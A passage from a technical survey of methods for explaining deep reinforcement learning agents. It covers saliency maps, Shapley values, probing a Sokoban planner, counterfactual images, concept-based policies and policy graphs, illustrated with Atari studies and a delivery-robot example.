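The sign gets twice the saliency of the wet floor, although only the floor affects which way the robot turns. Occlusion sensitivity, another common method, would give the floor no saliency at all, because it measures only the Q-value of the chosen action, and Q(right) stays at 6 when the floor is blurred. To answer "why right rather than left?", a method should measure the gap between Q(right) and Q(left), which goes from 1 to −2 when the floor is blurred and stays at 1 when the sign is blurred.

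Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found a related fault in real networks. They compared five saliency-map methods on Deep Q-Networks for four games. In one test, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer that outputs the Q-values. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal. Maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method changed relatively little when only this last layer was random. Replacing the blurs with black patches hardly helped, but measuring only the change in the chosen action's Q-value made the maps depend much more on the layer's weights. The fault therefore came from adding up the changes over all the actions.

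In another test, Huber and colleagues hid the whole image, uncovered it gradually from the most salient pixels to the least, and measured how quickly the network's output recovered. They did this separately for the overall value of the situation and for the advantage of the chosen action. No method was best at everything. When the hidden pixels were black, occlusion sensitivity did well on value, while SARFA, a method that looks for regions that matter specifically to the chosen action, did best on advantage in three of the four games.

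The results also depended on how the test hid the pixels. On Pac-Man, SARFA's maps scored 1.70 for advantage when the test replaced pixels with black, above the 0.06 for random maps. When the test used random noise instead, SARFA's maps scored −0.74, below the −0.22 for random maps. A saliency map therefore shows how sensitive the network is to one way of damaging the image.

### Following saliency through training

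In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) accept Atrey and colleagues' criticism and use saliency maps differently. They add up the saliency of all the pixels that belong to each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and average it over a fixed set of images. They call each object's share of the total the agent's "attention" to it. They repeat the measurement during training to see how the shares change. Because the images stay the same, any change must come from the network's weights. They then check the results with experiments on behaviour.

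In Breakout, agents trained with two algorithms that learn Q-values ended up giving about 60% of their attention to the bricks. Agents trained with two algorithms that adjust action probabilities directly gave them about 20%, even though three of the four algorithms reached similar scores. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the agents that attended most to them failed almost completely, while the others played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above made no measurable difference to any of the agents. Measuring attention had therefore revealed a weakness that was hidden by the game scores.

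The researchers also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned no reward. Agents still gave this ball some attention, and when they could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the useless one. This kept happening after the researchers swapped the balls' colours.

A third experiment is less convincing. A simulated arm had to press one of four buttons, and the agent gave more attention to its sense of the arm's position than to what it saw. The researchers suspected that the agent had memorized where the buttons were, so they trained new agents with buttons that moved. These agents gave more attention to the buttons. This shows that training with moving buttons changes what an agent relies on, but it doesn't show that the original agents had memorized the positions. The researchers could test that by moving the buttons for the original agents and seeing whether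 they miss.

Beylier and colleagues' main findings held up when they used other saliency methods. But people have to choose and label the objects, and an object's share of attention doesn't capture its relations to other objects, such as the distance between ball and paddle. An engineer could use the brick figures to predict that an agent would fail if the bricks changed colour, but not to work out what the agent was doing with the bricks.

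### Sharing out the credit

Hiding one region at a time can also miss information that appears twice. If a wet floor and a warning sign both indicate danger, hiding either one may change nothing, because the other is still visible. Shapley values deal with this by considering every combination of features. They come from game theory, where they divide the result of a joint effort among the players.

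Imagine that the features of a situation become known one at a time, in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the result at the moment it becomes known:

φ_i = average over all orders of [v(C with i) − v(C)]

Here C is the set of features known before feature i, and v(C) is the result when only those features are known. If three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament of 100, any two can pass a law but none can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Shapley values are the only division that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole change and that a player who never makes a difference gets nothing.

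The answer depends on what "result" means. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three meanings: the probability of the action, the reward the agent will receive, and someone's prediction of that reward. In its example, a car reads a direction and a distance from a road sign at each junction. The sign at the first junction points right and gives 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. Each turn reduces the reward by 1, and arriving adds 10. Either turn at the first junction leads to the destination by an equally long route, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the trip.

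To calculate v when some features are unknown, Beechey and colleagues average over the situations the car might be in that match the known features. With no features known, the car is equally likely to be at either junction, so the probability of turning right is 0.5. Knowing either the direction or the distance is enough to identify the junction, which makes the probability 1 at the first junction. The direction therefore adds 0.5 if it becomes known first and nothing if it becomes known second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The distance has the same value.

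| What the features influence | Junction 1: direction | Junction 1: distance | Junction 2: direction | Junction 2: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reward earned | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Predicted reward | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign affects which way the car turns but not what it earns, since both routes are equally good. At the second, a car that could see neither feature would turn the wrong way half the time and earn 4 on average instead of 9. The two features share the difference of 5. The last row shows only how seeing the sign changes someone's prediction. With no information, the prediction is 8.5, the average of 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. Seeing the first sign lowers it to 8, and seeing the second raises it to 9.

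The difference is even clearer in noughts and crosses. Two perfect players always draw, so no square helps to predict the result. But if the opponent has two in a row, those squares contribute a great deal to the reward the agent earns, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

In the road-sign table, the distance gets half the credit for the turn even though the car follows the arrow and ignores the distance. This is because the arrow and the distance always go together on the car's route, so the distance also indicates which way the car will go. An alternative is to replace each unknown feature with a value drawn at random from the car's other situations. The arrow then gets the full 0.5 and the distance gets 0, which describes this policy more accurately. But this method relies on what the car would do at a sign that points left and gives 10 miles, which never occurs,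 and a neural network's output there may be meaningless. Beechey and colleagues prefer their own version for this reason. A reader who doesn't know which version produced the numbers could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what the car uses.

The amount of calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. Beechey and colleagues describe a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper, which has 16 features and 65,536 combinations of them, as near the limit for exact results. An 80 × 80 image has 6,400 pixels. Sampling can give approximate values, but the features still have to be things people understand.

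### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The work described so far only queried the network, even when the weights were available. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines the network's internals. Its agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible. The agent is "model-free", which means that nobody gave it a world model or programmed it to search ahead. Yet it solves more puzzles if it has to stand still for a few steps before its first move, as though it were using the time to plan.

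Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They guessed that such an agent would track two things for each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if ever, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if ever. They looked for this information with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that make a prediction from a weighted sum of numbers inside the network. Each probe used the 32 numbers that one layer holds for a square to predict up, down, left, right or never.

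The probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes that saw only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of computation, paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and better routes replaced some impractical ones. The predictions also became more accurate while the agent stood still, which helps explain why waiting improves its play.

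A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Bush and colleagues changed the numbers inside the network. They designed puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and a pattern for a direction at the start of the long route. The edit succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also added random patterns of similar size.

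| Layer edited | Player rerouted | With random patterns | Box rerouted | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers predicted a particular change in behaviour over many steps and it usually happened. In the examples they show, the arrows for the rest of the route also changed, which suggests that the agent formed a new plan around the edit. So "it stepped down because it is going to push that box to the right" can be a true statement about what is happening inside the network.

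The researchers added the "never" patterns again at every step, so part of the edits' effect could have come from continually steering the agent away from those squares. Random patterns also worked about a third of the time in most cases, though results varied widely between patterns. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, and doesn't just extend them, comes mainly from examples in which a bad route disappeared. The experiment shows where the plan is and that it matters, but not how the weights calculate it.

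Sokoban also suits this method unusually well. The network has a grid of numbers that lines up with the board, so the researchers knew where to look for information about each square. They found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### What a value network has learned

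*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) examines whether another part of an agent, its value network, has learned how the agent's world works. During training, this network estimates how much reward is still to come. The agent plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or collecting a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes.

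The researchers edit one part of what the agent observes and measure how the value estimate changes. To collect a diamond, the agent needs an iron pickaxe. A network that had learned only that diamonds go with reward would always raise its estimate when a diamond was added, but one that had learned the rule should value a diamond and a pickaxe together more than either alone or neither. The network ranked the combination highest in 95.6% of 3,483 situations, compared with 25% for random ranking. It valued a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, more than an unripe one in 99.3% of cases. In 82% of cases, it valued visible water most when the agent was both thirsty and in poor health.

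The network also seems to have learned a cruder shortcut. Each achievement earns a point only once, and the agent has no memory of what it has already done, so the network seems to estimate progress from the agent's inventory. When the researchers swapped the inventories between an early and a late situation in the same episode, the late inventory lowered the network's estimate of the remaining reward in both situations in 89% of episodes. A fuller inventory usually means that less reward remains, but the shortcut could make the network undervalue a situation in which the agent is carrying a lot for some other reason.

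These experiments show that the value estimates respond to combinations of facts as the game's rules require. Naderi and colleagues call this an implicit world model. The finding is weaker than the term suggests, because a world model predicts the next state, and the network could rank these situations correctly without predicting any. The diamond situations also came from just before the agent collected a diamond, so they don't show whether the network recognizes one that is several obstacles away. The researchers edited only the observations, so they needed to query the value network but not to read its weights.

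The value network also doesn't choose the actions, and Naderi and colleagues did not test how the policy responded to the same edits. They do have evidence about why 69% of episodes ended with the agent walking into lava. Just before this happened, the estimated future reward was negative 72% of the time, and in 99% of cases the agent was low on food, water or energy. A starving agent would lose points as its health fell, but there was no penalty for dying in lava. When the researchers trained a new agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the habit disappeared, and the agent got better at the two hardest achievements. The retraining is the strongest evidence that the missing penalty caused the habit. The negative estimates fit this explanation, but on their own they could have just reflected what usually happened to the agent in such situations.

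### Why weights are not yet reasons

A deep network is hard to explain partly because it has so many weights, and partly because a large share of them contribute to every decision. This means a decision can't be traced along one short path, as it can in a decision tree, even one with thousands of nodes.

The computation is also spread out. In the Sokoban player, "never step here" is a pattern across many numbers in all three layers, and no single weight represents it. A weight's position in the list has no meaning either, because swapping two units in a layer along with their connections changes the list but not the policy. Researchers found the Sokoban pattern because they had guessed what to look for. If the delivery robot's network turned right whenever a ceiling lamp was reflected in the floor, a probe for "wet floor" might work very well, since wet floors reflect lamps, but the explainer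 would have the wrong reason for the turn. Only an edit that separates the two, such as a polished dry floor with the same reflection, would reveal the mistake.

Finally, many of the facts that make an action sensible lie outside the network and later in time. An agent's step into lava makes sense only given the health it would otherwise lose and the penalty it will not receive. Training adjusted the weights in response to those facts, but the weights don't necessarily record them. Even a plan decoded perfectly from the robot's network would show only where the robot is headed. If workers block the right corridor tomorrow, the same weights may produce the same plan and turn, but the parcel will not arrive.

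## What goes wrong when the agent's observations are heavily processed?

The delivery robot's camera takes colour pictures of the junction, but its policy may never receive them. Engineers usually shrink and simplify pictures first, and some agents then compress them again with their own network. An explanation that accurately describes what a person would notice in the corridor can therefore be wrong about why the policy chose an action, because the processing may have removed those details.

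### From the screen to the policy

Most agents that learn Atari games from pictures receive them through some version of the same pipeline. The console draws a colour picture of 210 by 160 pixels about sixty times a second. The pipeline then does the following:

1. It keeps every fourth picture and repeats the agent's last action in between.
2. It merges each picture it keeps with the one just before, because the console draws some objects only in alternate pictures.
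3. It converts the result to grey.
4. It shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels.
5. It gives the policy the latest four of these pictures together.

Shrinking a colour picture and turning it grey reduces it from 100,800 numbers to 7,056. The policy receives four of these grey pictures, or 28,224 numbers, which cover about a quarter of a second of play. The processing varies between papers. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, shrank the pictures to 80 by 80 and in most games kept only every eighth one. *GANterfactual-RL* also cut off the score and the remaining lives.

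DreamerV3 adds a learned processing stage. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the agent summarizes its history in a list of numbers, h, and encodes each picture as a second list, z. At each step it computes a new h from the previous h, z and action, then computes a new z from the current picture and the new h. The policy acts on h and z and never receives the picture itself. A decoder can turn h and z back into a picture, but the policy doesn't need it to act.

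### How a sensible explanation goes wrong

Processing can remove the very thing an explanation mentions. A common formula for turning colour into grey is

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

When a picture is converted to grey, a pure red sign, with a red value of 255, and a dark green sign, with a green value of 130, both get a value of 76. If the robot's policy receives only grey pictures, it is false to say that the robot turned right because the sign on the left was red, since the dark green sign would have given the policy exactly the same input. A brighter green sign would have changed the input and perhaps the turn, but only because of its brightness.

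Designers sometimes remove much more than colour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that saw only the moving objects, with everything else blanked out. In Ms. Pac-Man this removed the maze, yet the agent scored 5,880, compared with 3,174 for an agent that received ordinary grey pictures. "It turned because there was a wall ahead" can't describe what the first agent saw, because its input contained no walls. Its network had probably learned where the walls were, since the same maze kept coming back. River Raid, in which the player flies along a river, supports this reading. An agent that couldn't see the riverbanks scored 7,939, about the same as the ordinary agent's 7,849. When the river was changed to a straight one, its score fell to 2,904, while the ordinary agent's fell only to 6,689.

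Processing can also mix things together until no single input has a name. Even in the grey pictures, no pixel holds the speed of a ball, which appears only as a difference between pictures. Learned codes mix more thoroughly. Let w be 1 if the left floor is wet and 0 if it is dry, and let l be 1 if a lamp is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose the robot's encoder outputs two numbers:

u = w + l  and  v = w − l

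The robot turns right when u + v is more than 1. Since u + v = 2w, it turns right exactly when the floor is wet. But u is 1 both on a wet floor with the lamp off and on a dry floor with the lamp on, and the robot turns right in the first case and left in the second. So "It turned right because u was 1" doesn't explain the turn, and no everyday word for u would improve the explanation.

Finally, the reason for an action may no longer be in view. Suppose the robot passed a notice at the entrance warning of wet floors on the left, and remembered it. At the junction, the floor looks dry and the robot turns right. The current image alone cannot explain the turn. Singh and colleagues' coffee-making agent was in this position most of the time, because it could observe only a 7 by 4 window of a 15 by 15 world. If it walked towards a cow outside the window, its route came either from h or from habits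 learned in training and stored in the weights.

### Drawing a different picture

One response is to leave the policy's inputs unnamed and show people a counterfactual state as a picture. Olson and colleagues do this for Atari agents, using several networks that they train after the agent has finished learning:

1. An encoder compresses a game picture into 16 numbers. It trains against a second network that tries to guess the agent's action from those numbers, so it learns to leave out whatever gives the action away.
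2. A generator learns to redraw the picture from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It has to get the missing clues from the probabilities.
3. To explain a choice, the method takes the 256 numbers in the last layer before the agent's output, compresses them, and moves them as little as it can while making the wanted action more likely.
4. The agent's output layer turns the moved numbers into new action probabilities, and the generator redraws the picture to match.

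The method requires open access because steps 3 and 4 use the policy's internals. To test the pictures, Olson and colleagues trained two agents that played Space Invaders about equally well, though one couldn't see its own ship. After watching videos, 17 of 30 people picked out the flawed agent. After seeing ten counterfactual pictures for each agent, 27 did, and 60% could also name the flaw, which none of them had done after the videos. The generator moved the ship in some of the normal agent's pictures but never in the flawed agent's.

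Another 30 people saw real game pictures instead. For each situation, the researchers searched 25 million recorded pictures for the most similar one in which the agent had acted differently. Correct answers fell from 19 to 14 after these explanations, though the drop was not statistically significant. Even 25 million pictures often didn't include a close match, so the real pictures differed from the originals in many irrelevant ways.

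However, the agent received four small grey pictures, while the generator produced one colour picture. The generator was also trained without checking whether the agent would choose the wanted action when given that picture. *GANterfactual-RL* ran that check and found that Olson and colleagues' method succeeded in only 17–28% of cases.

*GANterfactual-RL* generates pictures more directly. It sorts recorded pictures by the action the agent chose, then trains a network to change a picture from one group so that it looks like it belongs to another. This requires only query access, and the agent chose the intended action for 46–70% of the generated pictures. But the network still generates only a single picture at a time. The researchers tested each picture by giving the agent four copies of it, so the agent's input showed no motion.

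Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, generate all four grey pictures, along with a colour one for people to look at. They use a saliency map to steer the changes, which makes their method only as good as the map. They compared the three methods on agents trained with three different algorithms. The table gives the range of success rates across these agents:

| Task | Olson and colleagues | *GANterfactual-RL* | Samadi and colleagues |
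|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway driving | 81–100% | 74–78% | 99–100% |
| Roundabout | Training failed | 28–82% | 60–100% |
| Pong | 71–96% | 66–85% | 94–100% |
| Space Invaders | 71–100% | 30–35% | 46–57% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 76–100% | 25–41% | 39–43% |

Olson and colleagues' method scored 17–18% on Space Invaders in the earlier comparison and 71–100% here. The two studies used different agents and settings, but another, simpler explanation for the high scores is that the method kept generating the same few scenes, as Samadi and colleagues found on Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. A stock scene that always makes the agent go left will pass the test every time, but it reveals almost nothing about why the agent just went right.

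Better pictures help people to some extent. *GANterfactual-RL* asked 81 people what mattered most to each of three Pacman agents. Participants scored an average of 1.65 out of 3 with its pictures, 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' pictures and 0.80 with no pictures. Neither kind of picture helped them decide which agent to use for a particular goal, and some participants complained about visual faults.

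An image can also differ from the agent's observation by only a few pixels and still show a situation the agent could hardly get into. In *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin (2025) therefore measures distance partly by how the agent's actions and chance events could lead to the new situation. In a user study, people understood the agent better with the resulting explanations than with those from a baseline method. The search for explanations struggled in a bike-sharing task with many possible actions.

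### When the decoder makes things up

A generator learns to draw likely pictures, so it fills gaps with whatever fits its training data. Olson and colleagues show a generated picture of Seaquest with two submarines, although the game has only one. In Samadi and colleagues' tests, the same method drew a second paddle in Pong, faded the ball and changed the score from 7–0 to 7–1. Someone who trusts the Pong picture might conclude that the agent was watching the score.

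Colour errors are harder to notice because the picture still looks normal. If the generator turns a red sign green, the change may be invisible to the policy. Generators also leave things out. Olson and colleagues had to ignore tiny background errors when training their generator, because otherwise it fitted the background and lost small objects such as bullets. A bullet missing from a decoded picture may still have been in the agent's input.

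An explainer can find which changes in a counterfactual picture affected the robot's action by undoing them one at a time. Suppose the picture shows a junction with a dry floor, a green sign and a second doorway, and the robot turns left when its policy receives it. The explainer restores the original sign, then the original wall, and the robot still turns left. When the wet floor is restored, the robot turns right, so the floor made the difference and the generator's other changes were unnecessary. Each version has to go through the robot's own pipeline, with the earlier pictures altered to match. Like hiding one region of an image at a time, this method can miss two changes that each suffice alone, so the explainer should also try combinations.

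### Concepts in the user's own words

Another approach is to explain the action in terms that users choose. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) ask users to list the concepts they think matter, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", and train a classifier to recognize each one in the agent's internal states. The user then proposes a different route, and the program explains why it would fail or be less efficient than the agent's.

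One example comes from Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player must jump over a skull to reach a key. The user asks why the agent didn't just walk left. The program lists the concepts that were absent when walking left failed, which might be "holding the key", "on a ladder" and "no skull on the left". It then takes random walks through nearby situations, looking for ones where walking left works. If it works without the key, the key can't be necessary. After ruling out every concept it can, the program reports one that remains. If none remains, it reports that the vocabulary is missing something. Because classifiers make mistakes, the full version lowers a concept's probability instead of ruling it out at once.

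The classifiers were more than 99% accurate, and the program found the right concept in every case tested. In 35 of 40 comparisons, people preferred these explanations to a plain statement of which step failed or what each step cost. In another study, 48 people had to solve a box-pushing puzzle without being told that they first had to turn on a switch. Those who received concept explanations after a mistake took 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those who received saliency maps.

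That study measured how quickly people learned the rules of the puzzle, not how well they understood an agent. The method also focuses on the rules. It assumes that the agent makes sound decisions according to a model that the program can sample, and it explains what that model rules out. A planner that searches the model rejects a route because a skull is in the way, but a trained network might avoid the same route because it had never tried it.

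*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) uses the same concepts to train the agent and to explain its moves to the user. Experts first write formulas that label moves with concepts, such as "blocks an opponent's win" in the board game Connect 4. Two networks then learn to represent each move and its written explanation as nearby points in a shared space. To explain a move, the program retrieves the nearest explanation. During training, it also uses the retrieved concepts to decide when to give the agent extra reward.

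Retrieval was about 88% accurate in Connect 4 and nearly perfect in Lunar Lander, after training on millions of labelled examples. The extra rewards let the Connect 4 agent reach a similar win rate with about 200,000 fewer training examples. Among 75 people who played Connect 4, those who saw the concept explanations improved significantly more than those who saw the moves' values, only the agent's moves, or no explanation. In Lunar Lander, where the agent acts many times a second, the full lists of concepts didn't help. People improved only when the program both dropped the less urgent concepts and grouped repetitive steps.

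These explanations can teach people to play better even if they don't reflect the agent's reasons for its moves. The retrieval program receives the board before and after the move but nothing from the policy, so two agents that make the same move for different reasons will get the same explanation. Rewarding an agent for blocking its opponent makes it more likely that the agent has learned to block, but the CoinRun agents show that an agent can earn a reward by following something that is only correlated with the reward.

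### Policies that receive named objects

A stricter solution is to give the policy only named concepts. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, convert each game picture into a list of objects with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed formulas calculate relations such as distance and speed, and a decision tree uses these to choose the action. In a skiing game, one such agent turns right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. The action can depend only on information in the list, so there are no unnamed inputs for the explanation to leave out.

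On nine Atari games, these agents did at least as well as agents with ordinary deep networks, although on some games they needed people to remove distracting concepts or add rewards. Their trees also revealed a flaw in how agents play Pong. The agent chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. It could do this because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height and the ball's height had a correlation above 99%. Deep networks had a similar weakness. Saliency maps marked the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible, but when the researchers made the opponent invisible, the networks played no better than chance. A new agent, trained with the opponent deleted from its list of objects, could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden.

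Hiding a paddle leaves some doubt, because a network might fail simply because the screen looks unfamiliar. A cleaner test keeps both paddles visible but stops the opponent from moving while the ball approaches the agent. This breaks the link between opponent and ball and should make the game easier. Blüml and colleagues ran it on agents with different inputs, all of which won ordinary games by the maximum 21 points:

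| What the agent receives | Score when the opponent stops |
|---|---|
| Four grey pictures | −4.4 |
| Pictures with the background removed | 20.0 |
| White boxes in place of objects | 11.3 |
| A list of objects and their properties | −21.0 |

The agent with the most readable input lost every point. Its input always included the ball's position, but it had learned to rely on something else. Delfosse and colleagues showed that names make such a shortcut easier to find, but names don't prevent it. The agents that received pictures of the objects did much better here, perhaps because the network relied on information near its own paddle, where the ball arrives.

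Object-based policies also need something to find the objects. Delfosse and colleagues mostly read the objects from the game's memory, which a robot in a corridor can't do. When they made the program miss 5% of objects and misplace the rest by a few pixels, neural networks that used the lists learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) replaces the memory readings with a trained object detector. If the detector mistakes something else for the ball, "It turned because the ball was low" can be true of the list but wrong about the game. Some things, such as the layout of a maze, don't fit on a list of objects.

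### Finding out whether a concept matters

As with the Sokoban player, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. In the robot's two-number code, half the difference between u and v is l, so a linear probe could detect the lamp with perfect accuracy. But the policy uses only u + v, which doesn't depend on the lamp.

The explainer can find this out by editing the code. On a dry floor with the lamp on, u is 1 and v is −1, and the robot turns left. Subtracting 1 from u and adding 1 to v changes the probe's output to "lamp off", but the robot still turns left. Adding 1 to both numbers instead makes the code indicate a wet floor, and the robot turns right. In a real network the directions are harder to separate, and an edit meant for one concept may change others.

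An explainer with only query access can test the policy by changing the scene. If two versions of a scene produce identical inputs after processing, the difference between them can't explain the action. If the inputs differ but the action probabilities stay the same, the difference reached the policy but had no effect on them in that scene. It may still matter in other scenes, so the explainer should repeat the test there.

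*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach on a large scale. It edits the memory of Atari games while they are running, so that the game itself draws the altered scene and the usual pipeline processes it. The changes, such as stopping all the cars on a road the player has to cross, should make a game no harder, and 128 people played a selection of the altered games to check this. Across 17 games, every type of agent scored lower on the altered versions, and the object-based trees lost the least, about 20%. A drop in score shows that an agent depended on whatever changed, but finding out how the agent used it takes a more specific test, like the one with the Pong opponent.

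To test for memory, the explainer has to keep the present scene the same and change the past. The robot could make the same trip twice, once past the notice about wet floors and once after someone has taken it down. If the camera pictures at the junction match and the robot turns right only on the first trip, the notice explains the turn. With open access to an agent like DreamerV3, a quicker test is to replace h with the h from another trip, encode the current picture again and see what the policy does. The swap may combine a past and a present that never occur together, so it is worth confirming the result with a real trip.

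## What can be learned about a private policy from outside?

Swapping one stored history for another requires a copy of the network, and even removing a notice requires some control over the robot's surroundings. A tenant who shares a building with another company's delivery robot may have neither. Unless a contract or law gives the tenant access to the policy, they can only watch the robot and record what it does. The record shows the robot's habits and helps predict its next move. It can also rule out some explanations, but several others usually remain possible.

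### Counting what the agent does

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed algorithms that let a robot describe its policy and answer people's questions about it. Researchers now call the structure behind such answers a policy graph. Building one takes three steps:

1. Record many examples of a state, the action the agent took there and the state that followed.
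2. Describe each state with a few true-or-false statements, such as "the left floor is wet". States with the same description count as one.
3. For each description, count how often the agent took each action and which description came next.

The counts give estimates of both the policy and how the world responds to it. Suppose the tenant records 200 trips through the junction. The left floor was wet on 140 of them, and the robot turned right on 133 of those. It turned right on 6 of the 60 dry trips. The graph gives a right turn a probability of 95% when the left floor is wet and 10% when it is dry. Hayes and Shah's approach answers "when does it turn right?" by looking for the shortest logical formula that separates the states where the agent takes the action from those where it doesn't, then putting that formula into a sentence. Here the sentence would be "when the left floor is wet".

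What people can learn from outside depends on the statements they choose to describe each situation. Without a statement about wetness, all 200 trips fall into one state, and the robot seems to turn right at random about 70% of the time. With too many statements, most descriptions occur only once or twice, and the counts are too small to reveal much. Observers also can't separate conditions that always occur together. If the cleaner puts out a yellow sign whenever the floor is wet, "when there is a yellow sign" fits the record as well as "when the floor is wet". To tell them apart, the tenant has to wait for a day when someone leaves the sign on a dry floor, whereas an explainer with query access could test the policy on that scene at once.

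Counting is harder with a team of robots that each see only their own surroundings, because the order of their tasks varies from run to run. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, draw a diagram of which tasks came before which, and leave two tasks unconnected if their order can't be determined from the record. For nine robots with seven search-and-rescue tasks, the diagram had 8 nodes and a set of policy graphs had 534, partly because each diagram covers one run and the graphs covered 100. The diagrams also let the program mark which requirements are uncertain. For example, it might answer that task A must be complete before two robots do task C, and that task B may also need to be complete.

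### Testing a supposed purpose

"Because the left floor was wet" gives the condition for a turn, but people who ask why an agent acted often want to know the purpose of the action. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) adds purposes to the graph as guesses that can be tested against the record. Each guess, called a desire, is a set of states together with the action that would fulfil the desire in those states. The record shows how often the agent reaches those states and how often it takes the action once there.

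One test of this approach used Overcooked, a game in which two agents put onions in a pot, wait for soup and deliver it. One supposed desire was to deliver soup, which an agent could fulfil when it held soup and faced the serving area. In a kitchen that kept the two players apart, one trained agent often added onions to pots but never delivered any soup. The guess that it wanted to deliver soup was wrong, perhaps because its partner was better placed to do so. Another agent in the same kitchen never reached a state where it could fulfil any of the listed desires, so the graph could not explain any of its behaviour.

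An agent spends most of its time on the way to such states. To cover these moments, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define the agent's intention to fulfil a desire d, when it is in state s, as the probability that it will go on to do so:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path)

The sum covers every path from s to a state where the agent could fulfil the desire, and a_d is the action that would fulfil it. Suppose the robot enters the lobby with a parcel. It goes to the lift 60% of the time and otherwise to a charging point, where its shift ends. From the lift it reaches the customer 90% of the time, and when it does, it always hands over the parcel. Its intention to deliver is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 in the lobby, 0.9 in the lift and 0 at the charging point. We can use the graph to explain why the robot entered the lift: doing so raised the probability of delivery from 0.54 to 0.9.

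The user also sets a probability threshold below which the program attributes no intention. With a threshold of 0.5, the program attributes an intention to deliver to the robot in the lobby, but with 0.6 it doesn't yet. A higher threshold makes the attributions more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained. In one Overcooked state, the probability of delivering soup was 0.82, and the program could also list the likely steps: fill a dish from the pot, move right, move down and hand the soup over.

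The name "intention" overstates this quantity, which measures only how often an outcome follows. If every route to the customer passes the kitchen, the robot also gets a high intention to pass the kitchen. The method can rule out a purpose that the behaviour doesn't serve, but it can't tell a purpose from a side effect when both always occur. Giving the robot a route that avoids the kitchen would distinguish the two.

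The graph is also little help in answering "why not left?". Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest working out how each action would affect the agent's intentions and comparing the two. But if the robot has never turned left at this junction, the record contains no left turns to count. They conclude that such questions need a causal model that goes beyond the observations.

### One tree for three predictions

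A policy graph requires someone to choose the descriptions in advance. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, let a decision tree find them. Their data are recorded states, actions and rewards in the order in which they occurred. An ordinary surrogate tree groups states in which the agent did the same thing. TripleTree looks for groups that are also alike in how much reward followed and in how the state was changing. It scores each possible split of the data as follows:

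Q* = θ_A × Q_A / I_A + θ_V × Q_V / I_V + θ_D × Q_D / I_D

A, V and D stand for action, value and direction of change. Each Q measures how much the split reduces variation in the corresponding quantity, each I is that quantity's variation in the whole data set, and the user sets the weights θ. The finished tree gives three predictions for each group of states and the probability of moving from that group to any other.

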